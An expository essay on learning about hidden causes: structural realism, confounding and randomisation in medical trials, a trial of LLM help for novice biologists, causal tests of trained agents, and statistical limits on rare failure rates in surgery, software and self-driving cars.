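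This seems to be the best of the replies, but Newman saw its drawbacks. People learn what "next to" means from things they perceive, and they have to extend the idea to the inside of an atom. And if they can know one thing about the unperceived world that isn't structural, it is unclear why they couldn't know others. An experimenter with a black box can probably accept these drawbacks, since anyone who presses a button to see what it does already has some idea of one thing making another happen.

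### From Fresnel to Maxwell

John Worrall revived structuralism in 1989 for a different purpose, to reconcile two arguments about whether to believe scientific theories. Hilary Putnam argued for belief on the grounds that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle" (quoted in Stemeroff 2022). The opposing argument is that scientists have abandoned many successful theories, so they will probably abandon today's as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Worrall answered that something important survives such changes, and his main example was the theory of light.

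In the early nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel explained light as vibrations in the ether, an elastic solid filling all space. James Clerk Maxwell later replaced this with waves in an electromagnetic field, and physicists eventually gave up the ether altogether. But they kept Fresnel's equations for reflection. For light polarised at right angles to the plane in which it strikes and leaves a surface, the reflected wave is smaller than the incoming one by the factor

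$$\frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)}$$

where $i$ is the angle at which the light arrives and $r$ the angle at which it continues inside the material, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. If it strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees, $r$ is about 28 degrees and the factor is about 0.30. Brightness goes with the square of this, so about 9% of the light is reflected. For Fresnel the size of the wave was a movement of the ether, and for Maxwell it was the strength of an electric field, but the 9% is the same. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is and right about its structure.

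Critics object that structure gets lost too. An elastic solid should also carry waves that vibrate along their direction of travel, as sound does, but Maxwell's theory has no such waves of light in empty space. So part of the ether theory's structure disappeared with the ether. In other cases the old equations survive only as approximations. Newton's momentum is $mv$ and Einstein's is $mv/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, where $c$ is the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed the two differ by 0.5%, but at 87% of it Einstein's is about twice Newton's.

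A structural realist can answer that approximate structure still counts as structure. It is harder to know in advance which parts will last. A physicist in 1830 who believed in the whole structure of Fresnel's theory would have believed in waves that do not exist. People could check the surviving equation with a lamp and a piece of glass, so someone who trusted only the observable results would have kept it too. Stemeroff notes that the survival of structure must show that both theories represent the same reality in some way. Otherwise, as Stathis Psillos argued, it may show only that scientists find it practical to reuse old equations.

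Worrall's position also needs an account of structure that goes beyond observable results. In 2001, he and Elie Zahar proposed that a theory's structural content is its Ramsey sentence, but Ketland's theorem implies that this content is little more than the observable results and a count of unobservable things.

### Do the hidden natures matter?

Two arguments suggest that even if physicists knew which relations are the natural ones and had found all the laws, they would still not know what things are like in themselves.

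In 1998, Rae Langton presented an argument that people can know how a thing relates to other things without knowing its nature, as an interpretation of Immanuel Kant. People learn about a thing only through its effects on them, directly or through instruments. These effects depend on its powers to act on other things. On Langton's reading of Kant, a thing's intrinsic properties do not fix its powers, so someone could know all its powers and still not know its intrinsic properties.

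Lewis reached a similar conclusion by a different route and called it *Ramseyan humility*. *Three Arguments For Humility* defines it as the thesis that nobody can know which properties fill the roles that the laws of a completed physics describe. Mass, for example, is whatever property makes things hard to accelerate and makes them attract each other. If the property that fills this role swapped places with the one that fills the charge role, every experiment would come out the same, so no evidence can show which of the two arrangements is ours. Looking inside, which would help with Ashby's devices, would not help here, because an observer would again know whatever they found by its effects.

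The argument assumes that a property is more than its role. Someone who thinks that being mass *just is* behaving as mass does will deny that the swap describes a second world. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, calls the argument "perhaps the most puzzling" that Lewis ever gave.

Knowing only relations may leave out nothing of value. Russell wrote that if one person sees red wherever another sees green, and green wherever the other sees red, the difference is "undiscoverable and harmless". But if one of them sees a single colour where the other sees two, others can discover the defect, and it matters. Similarly, swapping mass and charge would change no output for any input, so an engineer or a doctor would have no reason to act differently.

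This reply is convincing for prediction and control, but people care about other things too. Russell himself warned that beauty may depend on the actual qualities of things, and he excluded psychology from his claim that only structure matters, because psychologists study perceptions themselves. Someone who wants to know what another creature's experience is like may need to know more than structure.

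### Dropping the unobservable

In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), Carl Hempel examined an argument that scientists could leave unobservable things, which are hard to know, out of their theories. Scientists use terms such as "electron" to connect some observations to others. According to the argument, terms that fail to do this are unnecessary, and so are terms that succeed, because a law could then connect the observations directly.

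The logician William Craig had proved that a replacement without such terms always exists, provided a mechanical procedure can recognise the theory's axioms. A computer can then list everything that follows from the theory and keep the sentences that mention only observable things. Call the $n$th of these $S_n$. The $n$th axiom of the new theory is $S_n$ written $n$ times, with "and" between the copies. The repetition lets anyone check whether a sentence is an axiom by counting the copies and running the list for that many entries. Without it, they might search forever for a sentence that isn't on the list. The new theory has the same observable consequences as the old one.

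The new theory also has infinitely many axioms, and the procedure for writing them down uses the old theory. Hempel's deeper objection was that Craig's method keeps what follows from a theory by deduction, but scientists also use theories to draw conclusions that are only probable. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hempel, Carl Gustav (1905–1997)*, he concluded that an account of theories and evidence has to include these inductive consequences.

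His example was white phosphorus. In simplified form, the theory is that all white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire at about 30°C. A chemist who finds a waxy lump with the first three features will infer that it is probably white phosphorus and therefore probably catches fire at 30°C. But the theory does not imply that everything with those three features catches fire at that temperature, because some other substance might share them. Craig's method therefore omits the connection and keeps only truths of logic from this small theory. The Ramsey sentence loses the connection too, because it requires only that there is some property such that anything with it has all four features, and a property that nothing has meets that requirement. Raatikainen, in *Ramsification and Inductive Inference*, uses this kind of loss to argue against Ramsey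 sentences without relying on Newman's argument.

A defender of Craig's method could answer that the chemist can generalise directly from earlier lumps that had the three features and caught fire. That works if someone has tested such lumps. But the chemist may have one set of notes on how white phosphorus smells and dissolves, and another, from different samples, on when it catches fire. The word "phosphorus" connects the two sets of notes and gives the chemist a reason to keep the lump under water.

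## Showing that something has an effect without knowing how

A doctor can find out whether willow powder shortens fevers without knowing how the powder works, but needs to compare patients who take it with patients who don't. Edward Stone had no untreated patients. He could have looked for feverish people who took no powder, but if they were younger or less ill to begin with, the comparison would have misled him.

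Age and severity would then be *confounders*. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) defines a confounder as a variable correlated with both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Intervening does not by itself remove confounders. If a doctor gives the powder only to the worst cases, severity still distorts the comparison, because it determines who gets the powder and also affects how long the fever lasts.

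### What drawing lots achieves

Take four imaginary patients, and suppose we knew how many hours each one's fever would last with aspirin and without it:

| Patient | Hours without aspirin | Hours with aspirin | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| D | 22 | 18 | −4 |
| Average | 14 | 11 | −3 |

The *average effect* is the mean of the last column, so aspirin shortens these fevers by three hours on average. A real doctor can never complete this table, because each patient either takes the aspirin or doesn't.

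Suppose the doctor gives aspirin to C and D, who look worst. Their fevers last 16 hours on average, while those of A and B last 7, so aspirin seems to *add* nine hours. Write $Y_1$ for a patient's hours with aspirin and $Y_0$ for the hours without, and let $T$ mark averages over the treated and $U$ over the untreated. Then

$$Y_1^T - Y_0^U = \left(Y_1^T - Y_0^T\right) + \left(Y_0^T - Y_0^U\right)$$

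The first bracket is the real effect on the treated patients, −5 hours. The second is how much the groups would have differed if nobody had taken anything, 21 − 7 = 14 hours. The doctor sees only the sum, 9 hours.

Now suppose the doctor draws lots to choose two of the four. There are six possible draws:

| Patients given aspirin | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
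| Average of treated | 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Average of untreated | 21 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Difference | −15 | −6 | −3 | −3 | 0 | +9 |

The six differences average −3, exactly the true effect. They must, because each patient takes aspirin in three of the six draws and goes without in the other three, so every number in the first table counts equally often. The argument doesn't depend on any facts about enzymes or on a list of the confounders, so it covers even those that nobody has thought of.

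But a doctor makes only one draw, and with four patients the result can be badly wrong. Using more patients reduces the typical error, roughly in proportion to the square root of their number, so a trial a hundred times as large has about a tenth of the error.

The inference still assumes that one patient's aspirin does not affect another patient's fever. A similar assumption would fail for a vaccine that stops an infection from spreading. Staff must also treat and measure both groups in the same way, ideally without knowing who is in which group. The average effect can also differ from the effect on a single patient. Aspirin does nothing for B, for example, even if it lowers fever on average.

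### Washing hands in Vienna

In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics, the first staffed by doctors and medical students and the second by midwives. Stang, Standl and Poole re-analysed the records of Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician in the first clinic, in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (2022). Of the 18,793 women admitted to that clinic between July 1840 and October 1846, 2,117 (11.3%) died, mostly of childbed fever.

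In March 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed much the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from autopsies to women in labour. In May he had the staff start washing their hands in chlorine. From June 1847 to February 1849, 122 of 6,189 women died, or 2.0%.

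The hospital assigned women to the clinics by the day and hour they arrived rather than by lot. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, regard this as almost a randomised trial. Stang and colleagues are more cautious because the first clinic had such a terrible reputation that women tried to avoid arriving on its days, and healthy women could probably time their arrival better than sick ones.

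This would confound a comparison between the clinics, but it doesn't easily explain such a sudden fall within one of them. The death rate had also fallen to 4.9% the previous winter, when a different assistant was in charge and he and his students rarely did autopsies. It rose to 18.3% in April 1847, after Semmelweis returned and resumed autopsies, and fell again once the handwashing began. By 1848 the two clinics had the same death rate, 1.3%. A confounder would have had to change at the same times as the death rate, so the evidence is good even without random assignment.

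The theory was partly wrong. In October 1847 the staff examined a woman with a discharging cancer of the uterus and then examined other women in labour, who developed the fever and died even though no corpse was involved. Semmelweis widened his theory to include decaying matter from living patients, and the staff began washing between examinations as well. About thirty years later Louis Pasteur grew the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes* from the blood of a woman with childbed fever.

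Lynøe and colleagues think other doctors might have accepted the results if Semmelweis had presented the washing as a "black box procedure", without his theory. A professor in Copenhagen objected that the small amount of matter under a doctor's nails could not kill anyone. But the theory wasn't the only obstacle. Critics also attributed the results to chance, and a probable error in the tables supported their argument. The entry for February 1847 gives 912 births where 312 fits the percentage beside it, which lowers the death rate for the five months to May from 7.8% to 5.6%. However Semmelweis presented the results, accepting them also meant accepting that doctors had killed thousands of women. Even so, many doctors who rejected his theory took up the washing.

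### A treatment that worked on the wrong thing

After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that can turn into a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats, so doctors reasoned that the drugs should prevent sudden deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points, so chance is a poor explanation.

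The reasoning was right about the extra beats but wrong about survival, and the trial did not provide a better explanation. The researchers' abstract, reprinted in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, describes the mechanisms behind the excess deaths as unknown.

The danger had not become apparent during long use of the drugs either. According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), the drug companies had data on more than 3,000 patients, with no indication of an effect this serious. This may be partly because people with damaged hearts often die of rhythm disturbances anyway. Without a placebo group, it is hard to tell a death the drug caused from one it failed to prevent.

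The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses this case to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over mechanistic evidence. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a reply by Bennett Holman, who blames the influence of the companies that sold the drugs and thinks the case proves little about mechanistic evidence itself. Holman may be right about why so many doctors found the reasoning convincing. But the reasoning would have been incomplete even without the companies' influence, because suppressing extra beats is only one of the effects such a drug might have on the heart.

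### Praying for the past

In *Effects of remote, retroactive intercessory prayer on outcomes*, Leibovici (2001) used the records of 3,393 adults who had bloodstream infections at an Israeli hospital between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000, years after the patients had gone home or died, he randomly divided them into two groups, and someone said a short prayer for the recovery of one group.

*Prayer and healing* reports that mortality was 28.1% in the prayer group and 30.2% in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the prayer group had very slightly shorter hospital stays ($P = 0.01$) and fevers ($P = 0.04$). A *P* value of 0.01 means that if prayer did nothing, a difference at least this large would turn up in about one trial in a hundred.

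If the past cannot change, each patient's two entries in a table like the one above, with prayer and without, are the same. The true effect is then exactly zero, and any difference between the groups comes from the random assignment. Leibovici later called his article a "non-study". In *Divine intervention?*, Jørgensen, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009) think he meant it to amuse, and note that it appeared in the *British Medical Journal*'s Christmas issue. A review of prayer trials nevertheless included it, and gave it 75% of the weight in the analysis of deaths.

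### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

These cases bear on a proposal in Russo and Williamson's *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). They hold that to establish a causal claim in medicine, one normally has to show that the supposed cause and effect are correlated after allowing for confounders, and that some mechanism links them and can account for the correlation. The second condition requires showing only that such a mechanism exists, without having to know its details.

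The rival view is that good trials are enough to show that a treatment works. Howick cites aspirin for pain, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation, which doctors accepted without knowing how they worked. Williamson replies that trials can themselves show that a mechanism exists. If enough large, careful trials have consistent results, and the evidence rules out chance, bias and confounding, then causation is the remaining explanation, and causes work through mechanisms of some kind.

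This reply accounts for CAST, where the trial established the harm but the mechanism stayed unknown. It also makes the two views hard to tell apart, since they agree whenever the trials are good and no other evidence counts against a mechanism. They differ over whether other evidence about mechanisms can replace or overrule a trial.

Williamson thinks it can do both. His example of replacing a trial is a machine that puts oxygen into the blood of newborn babies whose lungs are failing. Early studies without random assignment suggested that it raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood very well how it worked. Researchers ran at least five randomised trials anyway, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson agrees with the philosopher John Worrall that the trials were unnecessary. The doctors who prescribed encainide also thought they understood their treatment.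 But their evidence was mostly about heartbeats, while the studies of the machine had counted survivors.

Leibovici's prayer trial is an example of a result that established science overrules. The trial used random assignment and a large group, but its result still doesn't persuade, because established science leaves no room for a mechanism by which the prayer could have worked.

Howick himself takes a middle position. In a 2011 passage that *Evaluating the UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's position* quotes, he accepts giving mechanisms little weight on the whole but allows that they "can provide strong evidence in certain well-defined cases". This seems roughly right. Evidence against a mechanism can be stronger than evidence for one, because a good reason to think that no route exists applies to every possible route, while finding one route by which a drug could improve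 survival leaves open all the others by which it might kill. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* says, with CAST in mind, that researchers who identify some mechanisms correctly often miss others.

People can be wrong about that too. The professor in Copenhagen was sure that a trace of matter under a fingernail could not kill, but he was relying on nineteenth-century ideas about disease, which had far less evidence behind them than the belief that causes come before their effects.

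### How mechanisms set the odds

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to weigh a trial against what people already knew:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result, if the treatment works})}{P(\text{result, if it does not})}$$

Jørgensen and colleagues contrast prayer with a new anti-inflammatory drug that resembles existing drugs and has worked in animals. Suppose that trials of the drug and of retroactive prayer each produce a result that is ten times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't. If the odds that the drug works were even before the trial, they are now ten to one, a probability of 91%. If the chance that retroactive prayer works was one in a million, it is now about one in 100,000. So the same trial result can justify belief in one treatment and not in another.

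Knowledge of possible mechanisms affects how likely a treatment seems to work before the trial. A treatment can work only if it has some route to the outcome, so the probability that it works cannot exceed the probability that such a route exists. For prayer in general, Jørgensen and colleagues list three assumptions: that there is a god, that prayer can reach this god, and that the god responds by changing what would otherwise have happened. The probability that all three are true can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. Retroactive prayer also requires a way to change the past.

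Williamson objects that the starting odds are subjective, and the figure of one in a million is invented. But starting from one in 10,000 would still leave only about one chance in a thousand. His own approach is also subjective, because it requires someone to judge how strongly established science counts against a mechanism.

In CAST the data could outweigh even strong expectations. Suppose a doctor thought it 99 times as likely that the drugs halved the death rate as that they doubled it. The two groups were almost the same size, so if the drugs doubled the death rate, about two deaths in three would occur in the drug group, and if they halved it, about one in three. Each death in the drug group therefore doubles the odds in favour of harm, and each death in the placebo group halves them. With 63 deaths against 26, the odds shift by a factor of

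$$2^{63-26} = 2^{37} \approx 137\text{ billion}$$

No real trial is that decisive, because somebody might have swapped the labels on the bottles. If the chance of such a mistake is one in a thousand, even life-saving drugs had about a one in a thousand chance of producing these results that way, so the factor can't be much more than 1,000. That is still enough to turn odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the drugs into about 10 to 1 against.

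The same limit applies to trials of prayer. If error or fraud has one chance in a thousand of producing a positive result, a single positive trial of any size could raise the probability that prayer works from one in a million to only about one in a thousand. Positive trials by other, independent teams could raise it further, because they would be unlikely to share the same flaw.

### Trials of AI tools

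A trial can also measure an AI tool's effect on its users without anyone looking inside the tool. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) help novices with laboratory work. Governments and AI companies worry that LLMs could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. LLMs do well on written biology tests, but those tests don't measure what a beginner can do in a laboratory with an LLM's help.

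The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not.

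The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the LLM group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with LLMs cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Only nine people succeeded, so two more successes in the LLM group would have put that group ahead.

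This does not show that LLMs made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. The real rates were so low that, by their estimate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The LLM group did somewhat better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the internet group ($P = 0.059$). After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also devised an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated from it that LLMs multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

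Some comparisons in the study may be biased despite the random assignment. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the LLM group did significantly better at growing cells, 79.7% to 62.5%. But people attended after they were assigned to groups, and if LLMs affected who stayed, those who remained in the two groups may no longer be alike. People who used LLMs more did no better at growing cells, but they may have used them more because they were struggling.

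The trial measured the effect of *access* to particular models on beginners who had four hours of training in using them. The participants began with models such as Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Those models are now more than a year old and companies have released much stronger ones, so the result is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with help from today's models.

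### Experiments on the agents themselves

Researchers can also run experiments on an AI system to find out what drives its behaviour. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind did this with small trained agents in simulated worlds. One was a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. In the mazes the researchers started from, the pill was always on the left with one kind of floor and on the right with the other.

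Two agents, A and B, found the pill almost every time. When the pill was on the left, each agent went left with an estimated probability of 0.996. An observer could not tell from this whether an agent was following the pill or the floor, because the floor was perfectly confounded with the pill's location.

The researchers then decided at random whether to move the pill, leaving the floor alone. When they placed the pill on the left this way, B still went left with probability 0.996, but A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance. Changing the floor instead almost completely determined where A went and hardly affected B. They differed because A was trained only on mazes in which the floor matched the pill's position, while B was trained on all four combinations.

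These were toy worlds, and the researchers had built the confounder themselves. They point out that in general it can be much harder to work out *which* feature an agent relies on than to discover that it doesn't rely on the intended one. But their simulator could return an agent to an earlier moment, change one thing and run it again with the same random numbers. This let them fill in both columns of the table for an agent, which no doctor can do for a patient.

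## Putting a limit on how often it fails

Sometimes the event that matters has not happened yet, so there is nothing to count. During the boom in keyhole surgery in the 1990s, some surgeons reported series of operations without a single death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that complications could still happen and recommended a simple rule for working out how large the risk could be.

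### The rule of three

Suppose an operation goes wrong with probability $p$, and the operations are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The chance that $n$ in a row go well is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 1%, a surgeon would get through 300 operations without a complication about 5% of the time. For any $n$, the risk at which a clean record has only a 5% chance is

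$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 300 operations, the exact limit is 0.994% and the rule gives 1%. For ten operations, the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule only for series of more than 30 operations.

Statisticians call this limit a 95% upper confidence bound. If the true risk were above it, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. The probability that the risk is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the surgeon had reason to believe beforehand. A record with some failures has a limit too. For rare events, the 3 becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

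The rule gets around Moore's theorem, by which no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine, by assuming that the presses are independent. If a lamp has stayed dark through 1,000 presses, the rule gives it at most a 0.3% chance of lighting on the next one. But a machine that counts its presses and lights the lamp on press 1,001 is certain to light it. The independence assumption excludes this machine, and the 1,000 presses are no evidence for that assumption.

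Even a program that always does the same thing in the same circumstances has a probability of failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) explain in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that this is because nobody knows beforehand which circumstances make the program fail or when they will arise. The tester therefore has to draw test cases at random, with the same probabilities as in real use. Three hundred near-copies of one easy case provide little more evidence than a single test. If the mix of cases later changes, the limit no longer applies.

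The bound also holds only if the tester notices every failure. If the checks miss half of them, a clean record limits only the rate of failures that the checks can catch, and the bound on the overall failure rate doubles to $6/n$.

### A billion hours

American aviation guidance set a target for catastrophic failures in airliners of less than $10^{-9}$ per hour of flight, or one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

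By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years for a single copy. At NASA, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so even a test of 10,000 copies would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. They thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

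One way engineers have tried to get around this is to run the tests faster than real time. That works for a system that needs to respond only once a day. If each response takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli put the expected test time at 1.3 years. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second and usually uses most of its capacity, which leaves little room to speed it up.

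Another method is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures, its testers had run it for 6,380 units of time and estimated that it would run for another 289 before the next failure. After 130 failures, they had run it for 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054. The total testing time had increased almost twelvefold, but the estimate had increased less than fourfold. This is probably because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found first, so each fix improves reliability less than the one before. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, which may be worse than the old one.

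Butler and Finelli extended such a trend in six experimental programs to the aviation target. In one program, the failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy seems more promising. Suppose that three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and a voting device takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail on the same input is about

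$$3p^2 = 3 \times (10^{-6})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

At one input per second, this comes to about one failure in 100 million hours, which is still ten times the target rate. Versions that each failed on only one input in ten million would meet the target if they failed independently, and someone could run enough tests to show that each version was that reliable. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others for every team.

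Testing cannot easily show that versions of a program fail independently either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failures, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

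The last resort is to trust the track record of the people who built the system. If a team has succeeded on all of its $n$ previous projects, and we start out knowing nothing about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successful projects that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the new system misses its target.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

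Littlewood and Strigini preferred a direct answer to the question of how long a system will go on working. Suppose a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and let $\lambda$ be its unknown number of failures per hour. They start from a *flat prior*, which treats every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible before the test. At rate $\lambda$, the chance of a clean run is $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. By Bayes' theorem, the probability density for $\lambda$ after the test is then $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$, where the factor $t_0$ makes the total equal to 1. Averaging the chance of surviving another $t$ hours over all these rates gives

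$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. A program that has worked for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of working for another 1,000, a 99% chance of working for another 10 hours and a 10% chance of working for another 9,000. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion more hours must first see the program work for a billion hours.

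The flat prior gives a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour the same weight as a rate between zero and one, which Littlewood and Strigini admit is unrealistic. Another prior meant to represent knowing nothing, which favours low rates in proportion to $1/\lambda$, gives no usable forecast when there have been no failures. So they also asked what an engineer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, the engineer must already have given it a 46% chance, so the test raised the probability by only four percentage points.

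The belief may still be right, but it needs its own evidence. Such evidence often exists for a bridge. Engineers can build it to carry much more than the expected load, and a bridge that holds under a heavy load will normally hold under a lighter one. They can't reason this way about software, because a program may work on one number and fail on the next.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their earlier message still held. Cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the simulation was faithful and the checks caught every failure. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for Sizewell B, a reactor licensed in the early 1990s.

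They also corrected a common misreading of their paper, that nobody could justify claiming a failure rate below a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence someone can feasibly collect. If they rewrote the paper, they said, they would put more emphasis on how confident an engineer can be in a claim.

### What 99% confidence is worth

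Bishop and colleagues examined this question for safety systems that act only on demand, such as one that shuts down a reactor. The software protection system at Sizewell B was originally meant to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the regulators accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. At one stage the reasoning seems to have been that people who were fairly confident of the one in 10,000 figure could safely treat one in 1,000 as true.

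How confident would they have to be? Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system's failure probability is under 0.001, and will say nothing more. The chance that it fails on the next demand is the average of the possible failure probabilities, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each one is. The expert's statement leaves many sets of weights open. In the worst of them, the whole 99% sits right at 0.001 and the other 1% sits at 1, a system that fails every time:

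$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.01099$$

In general, if the expert has doubt $x$ about a claimed limit $y$, the worst case is

$$y(1-x) + x = x + y - xy$$

So the expert may have to accept a failure probability of about 0.011, eleven times the limit in the original claim. Almost all of it comes from the expert's 1% doubt. Claiming a lower limit with the same confidence would hardly help, because even an expert who was 99% sure that the system could never fail would be left with 0.01. To justify a limit of 0.001 this way, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure of a limit of 0.0001.

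A few successful tests greatly reduce the worst-case average chance of failure. One success rules out a system that fails every time, so the 1% of doubt must now go on something less extreme, though a system that rarely fails would add little to the average. After 50 successes, the average is highest if the doubt goes on a system that fails about once in 50 demands. Bayes' theorem then gives an average of 0.00107, close to the original claim of 0.001. Someone who relied on testing alone would need about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident of 0.001.

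The reduction in testing depends on the expert being right to be 99% sure, and 50 tests are a poor check on that. The method also can't establish a failure rate below 0.001, however many tests succeed, because the worst case puts the expert's 99% probability at exactly that rate. Bishop and colleagues remove this limit by letting the expert give some probability to the system being perfect. With enough successes, even a small probability of perfection grows towards certainty. They think experts would find this probability easier to judge than a tiny failure rate, at least for a simple system with a proof of correctness, because an expert can have reasons to believe that the designers got it completely right.

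*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several limits from the rule of three compounds their pessimism. If ten parts have each passed 300 independent tests, the rule gives each part a limit of 1%, and adding these limits suggests that something might go wrong 10% of the time. But if the ten risks did add up to 10%, the chance of passing all 3,000 tests would be about $0.05^{10}$, or one in ten trillion. Treating the tests as a single record gives a limit of 1% for all ten parts together.

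*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects more broadly that cautious figures can lead to worse decisions later, and concludes, "It is better to be candid than conservative". It recommends putting everything one knows into the prior and reporting the full range of uncertainty. This is good advice for a doctor choosing between two treatments, because exaggerating the risk of one may push patients towards the other. For a regulator who has to rely on an expert employed by the manufacturer, a figure that errs in a known direction may be worth using despite this drawback.

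### Counting miles

Cars need far less than a billion hours, because people crash them so often. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Driving to Safety*, which asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the distance that would show a rate no worse than this is

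$$\frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has now almost covered that distance. In a post of 24 September 2026, it reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June. It also reported 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death, than human drivers had in the same places.

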